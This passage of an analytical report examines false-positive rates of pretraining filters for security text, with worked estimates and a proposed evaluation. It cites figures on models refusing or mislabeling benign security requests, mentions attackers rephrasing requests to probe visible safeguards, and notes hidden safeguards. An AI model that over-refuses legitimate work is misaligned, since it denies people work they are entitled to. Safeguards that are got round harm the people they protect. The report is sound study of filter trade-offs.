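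*Trident* also hints at how a capable model performs when its job is to judge the text. Gemini labeled 8.8% of the benign programs as malware, in one case partly because the program changed the computer's proxy settings. A filter would instead judge whether a text is dangerous for a model to learn from, but it would face the same difficulty, because ordinary administration can look like an intrusion.

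### Why it might make fewer

Many of the students asked for help changing or probing a machine. A filter classifies text by its content rather than responding to requests, so this source of error should mostly disappear.

A filter can also use the whole document, including parts that reveal the document's purpose, such as an agency's name or a list of recommended fixes. This helps less with long documents, because a classifier can only read so much text at once. The one O'Brien and colleagues used takes at most 8,192 tokens at a time, or roughly 6,000 words of ordinary prose. Most blog posts would fit, but a long advisory might not, and its appendix of commands could end up in a chunk without any heading or advice.

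The lowest rates in the table come from tasks that resemble reading. Google's safeguards blocked 3 of 500 malware reports, and a sample of that size makes a true rate above 2% unlikely. Fable's classifiers blocked none of the 15 computer security questions, which is weaker evidence. The zero for log analysis at the competition is weaker than it looks, because the program Campbell and colleagues used checked for that category last. It would have counted a student's question about how to search a log for signs of a breach as incident response, so the zero covers only log requests that contained none of the other seven categories' keywords.

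A filter may also need a smaller safety margin, because attackers cannot keep rephrasing a request until it gets through. Anthropic made a similar argument in June about some Fable 5 safeguards that it had hidden from users. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), it said that visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, whereas hidden ones can be narrower and cause "very few false positives". Anthropic gave no false positive rate and apologized for hiding the safeguards, but its reasoning still applies to a filter, which nobody outside the company can probe.

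A removal rate near 1% is plausible for narrative reports, but somewhat optimistic, since the biology filter often removed nontechnical articles about the pandemic. For reports full of commands, the competition's 34.3% is a pessimistic estimate. It comes from requests rather than documents, and the phrase search probably inflated it. The overall 12.2% doesn't correspond to any natural group of documents and is useful only as a middle value.

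### An illustrative estimate

Suppose a developer's training data include 100,000 security documents, 20,000 hazardous and 80,000 benign. A filter with 95% recall would remove 19,000 of the hazardous ones. These figures are invented, only to show what the borrowed rates would imply.

| False positive rate | Benign documents removed | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 800 | 96% |
| 12.2% | 9,760 | 66% |
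| 34.3% | 27,440 | 41% |

A real training set would probably contain many more such documents. *RedSage* (2026), which describes another language model for security, collected about 459,000 from trusted security sources alone. The hazardous share could also be much lower than 20%. If only 5,000 of the 100,000 documents were hazardous, a filter with a false positive rate of 12.2% would remove 11,590 benign documents, and its precision would drop to 29%.

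But a single rate for all benign documents is unrealistic. Suppose 60,000 of them are narrative and 20,000 are technical, with a different rate for each.

| Benign documents | Number | False positive rate | Removed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Narrative | 60,000 | 1% | 600 |
| Technical | 20,000 | 34.3% | 6,860 |
| Total | 80,000 | 9.3% | 7,460 |

The filter removed a third of the technical reports, and these make up 92% of the benign documents lost. This loss is easy to miss in a summary that gives only the 9.3% average, which is lower than the competition's overall refusal rate and might look tolerable. If the technical reports were also three times as long as the narrative ones, the filter would have removed 18% of the benign text.

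The result for technical reports depends heavily on the 34.3% refusal rate. If the phrase search made mistakes on malware questions at the same rates as in the sample that human readers checked, the true refusal rate for those questions would be about 26%. The filter in the example would then remove about 5,100 technical reports, which is still a quarter of them.

An overall score can hide a large loss in one area. Vals AI, which runs independent tests of AI models, scored Fable 5 with and without the fallback model's answers. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, counting Fable's refusals as failures lowered its overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but lowered its score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 93.18% to 55.56%. A developer who checked a filtered model with one broad security test could similarly miss the loss of the malware reports.

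### How the label changes the result

Suppose each of the 20,000 technical reports contains at least one working command, and the developer decides to treat any such document as hazardous. Removing those reports is then the developer's policy rather than an error, so the filter's scores are very different even though it removes the same documents as before.

| | Working commands allowed | Any working command is hazardous |
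|---|---:|---:|
| Hazardous documents | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Hazardous documents removed | 19,000 | 25,860 |
| Benign documents removed | 7,460 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 9.3% | 1% |
| Precision | 72% | 98% |
| Recall | 95% | 65% |

The stricter label would probably change the filter too. A developer who wanted 95% recall would have to lower the threshold until the filter removed 38,000 of the 40,000 hazardous documents. At least 18,000 of those would be technical reports, because the original hazardous group has only 20,000 documents. Analysts' models would then lose at least 90% of the technical reports, while the published false positive rate could easily be lower than the original 9.3%.

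The label is hard to choose because the most useful reports are often the most detailed. *MiST* (2026) describes using GPT-5 mini to select blog posts for training a security model. GPT-5 mini was to keep posts with "concrete, actionable descriptions of threats, attacker behavior, and real-world incidents" and leave out those that were high-level or purely defensive. A filter that flagged actionable descriptions of attacks would remove many of the posts selected for that training.

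The right label may also change over time. In a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic imagines a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in a widely used logging program. It would have helped attackers a great deal in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but would give them nothing new today because every scanner detects it. Similarly, a developer could keep detailed reports in the training data if they cover old flaws that most companies have fixed. The filter would then need each document's date and the current status of the flaw. Some risk would remain, because attackers still break into machines that nobody has updated.

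### Copies and paraphrases

A report that the filter removes may survive in other forms. Agencies often post a joint advisory on several websites, security firms summarize it, and journalists write about it. If a filter had a 34.3% chance of wrongly removing each of three copies, and the decisions were independent, it would remove all three only 4% of the time.

The filter's decisions on copies of the same report are not independent, though. A classifier gives identical text the same score, and developers usually delete duplicates before training, so exact copies do little to keep a report in the training data. A partial copy can still get through if it omits the passage that set off the filter.

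Paraphrases help more, but they mainly preserve the general outline of an attack. A news article about the Medusa group would probably pass the filter, and a model could learn from it whom the group attacks and how it gets in. The article would be unlikely to include the commands, the traces they leave in a log or a rule that detects them. These details also make a technical report likely to fail the filter, so the filter would tend to remove the knowledge that is least likely to appear in other documents.

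The same redundancy helps attackers. *DETER* (2026), which proposes suppressing a dangerous capability during pretraining, argues that the data left after filtering still teach the target subject, and that stricter filtering removes more of both the unwanted and the wanted knowledge. If enough paraphrases survive to keep an analyst's model well informed, some knowledge of how to attack will survive too. A developer who wants to remove that knowledge may filter more strictly and lose the paraphrases as well.

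A security team with an open-weight model could try to restore the lost knowledge by training the model further. *RedSage* describes two collections, one curated and one gathered from trusted sources, that together contain about 850 million tokens. That is nearly three times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used when they tried, mostly without success, to restore filtered biology knowledge. It is unknown whether it would be enough to restore security knowledge.

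### A direct test

A developer could avoid most of this guesswork by running a filter over threat intelligence and counting the mistakes. Researchers outside the companies could do it too. O'Brien and colleagues have published their filtering code, and the WMDP benchmark comes with texts on offensive hacking that could serve as hazardous examples for training a classifier.

Much of the test material also exists. It should include several types of text, because the errors are likely to differ among them.

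| Type of text | Possible source | What it would test |
|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK pages | MITRE's public catalogue | Short descriptions of techniques |
| Government advisories | CISA, the NSA and their partners | Long documents with command appendices |
| Vendor reports | Security firms' blogs and the reports in CyberSOCEval | Detailed accounts of real incidents |
| Ordinary technical text | The Linux manuals and command guides in *RedSage* | Commands with no attack around them |
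| Attack material | The payload examples and hacking tutorials in *RedSage* | Recall |

Two analysts should label each document before they know what the filter decided. They should judge separately whether it contains anything an attacker could reuse as is, and whether a model for defenders should learn from it. Researchers could then calculate the filter's error rates under a strict label and a lenient one from the same set of decisions. They should also publish how often the analysts disagreed, since even experts using the same scale disagreed about some of the code in CyberDualEval.

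Each type of document needs a large enough sample. Finding no errors in 300 documents would put the true error rate below about 1%. Measuring a rate near 34% to within 5 percentage points takes about 350 documents. The 45 reports Deason and colleagues used would measure it only to within about 14 points. Labeling 350 documents of each of the five types would take about 580 hours, with two ten-minute readings per document. Running the filter on them would take almost no time, since the one O'Brien and colleagues built processed more than 400 million documents in about a day and a half on 80 processors.

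For each benign type, the results should include the false positive rate and the share of text removed. Recall on the attack material is also essential, because a filter that removed nothing would have a false positive rate of zero.

Researchers could help explain the errors by running altered copies of each advisory through the filter, one without its commands and another without its heading and the agencies' names. If an advisory passes only once the commands are gone, removing individual tokens is a promising alternative to removing the document. If an advisory fails once the heading and names are gone, the filter is using evidence about the publisher, and the developer could include that evidence with every chunk.

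Counting a filter's errors would still not show how much knowledge of threat intelligence a model loses. To find out, researchers would have to train models on filtered and unfiltered data and give them the CyberSOCEval questions without the reports. A lower score for the filtered model would be meaningful only if the unfiltered model, answering from memory, did clearly better than random guessing, which gets about 1.7% of the questions right. Training these models would cost far more than counting errors. O'Brien and colleagues did their training runs under a computing contract worth $476,000. Counting errors requires no new language model, and a company that already filters security text could publish its error rates for each type of document without revealing how the filter works.
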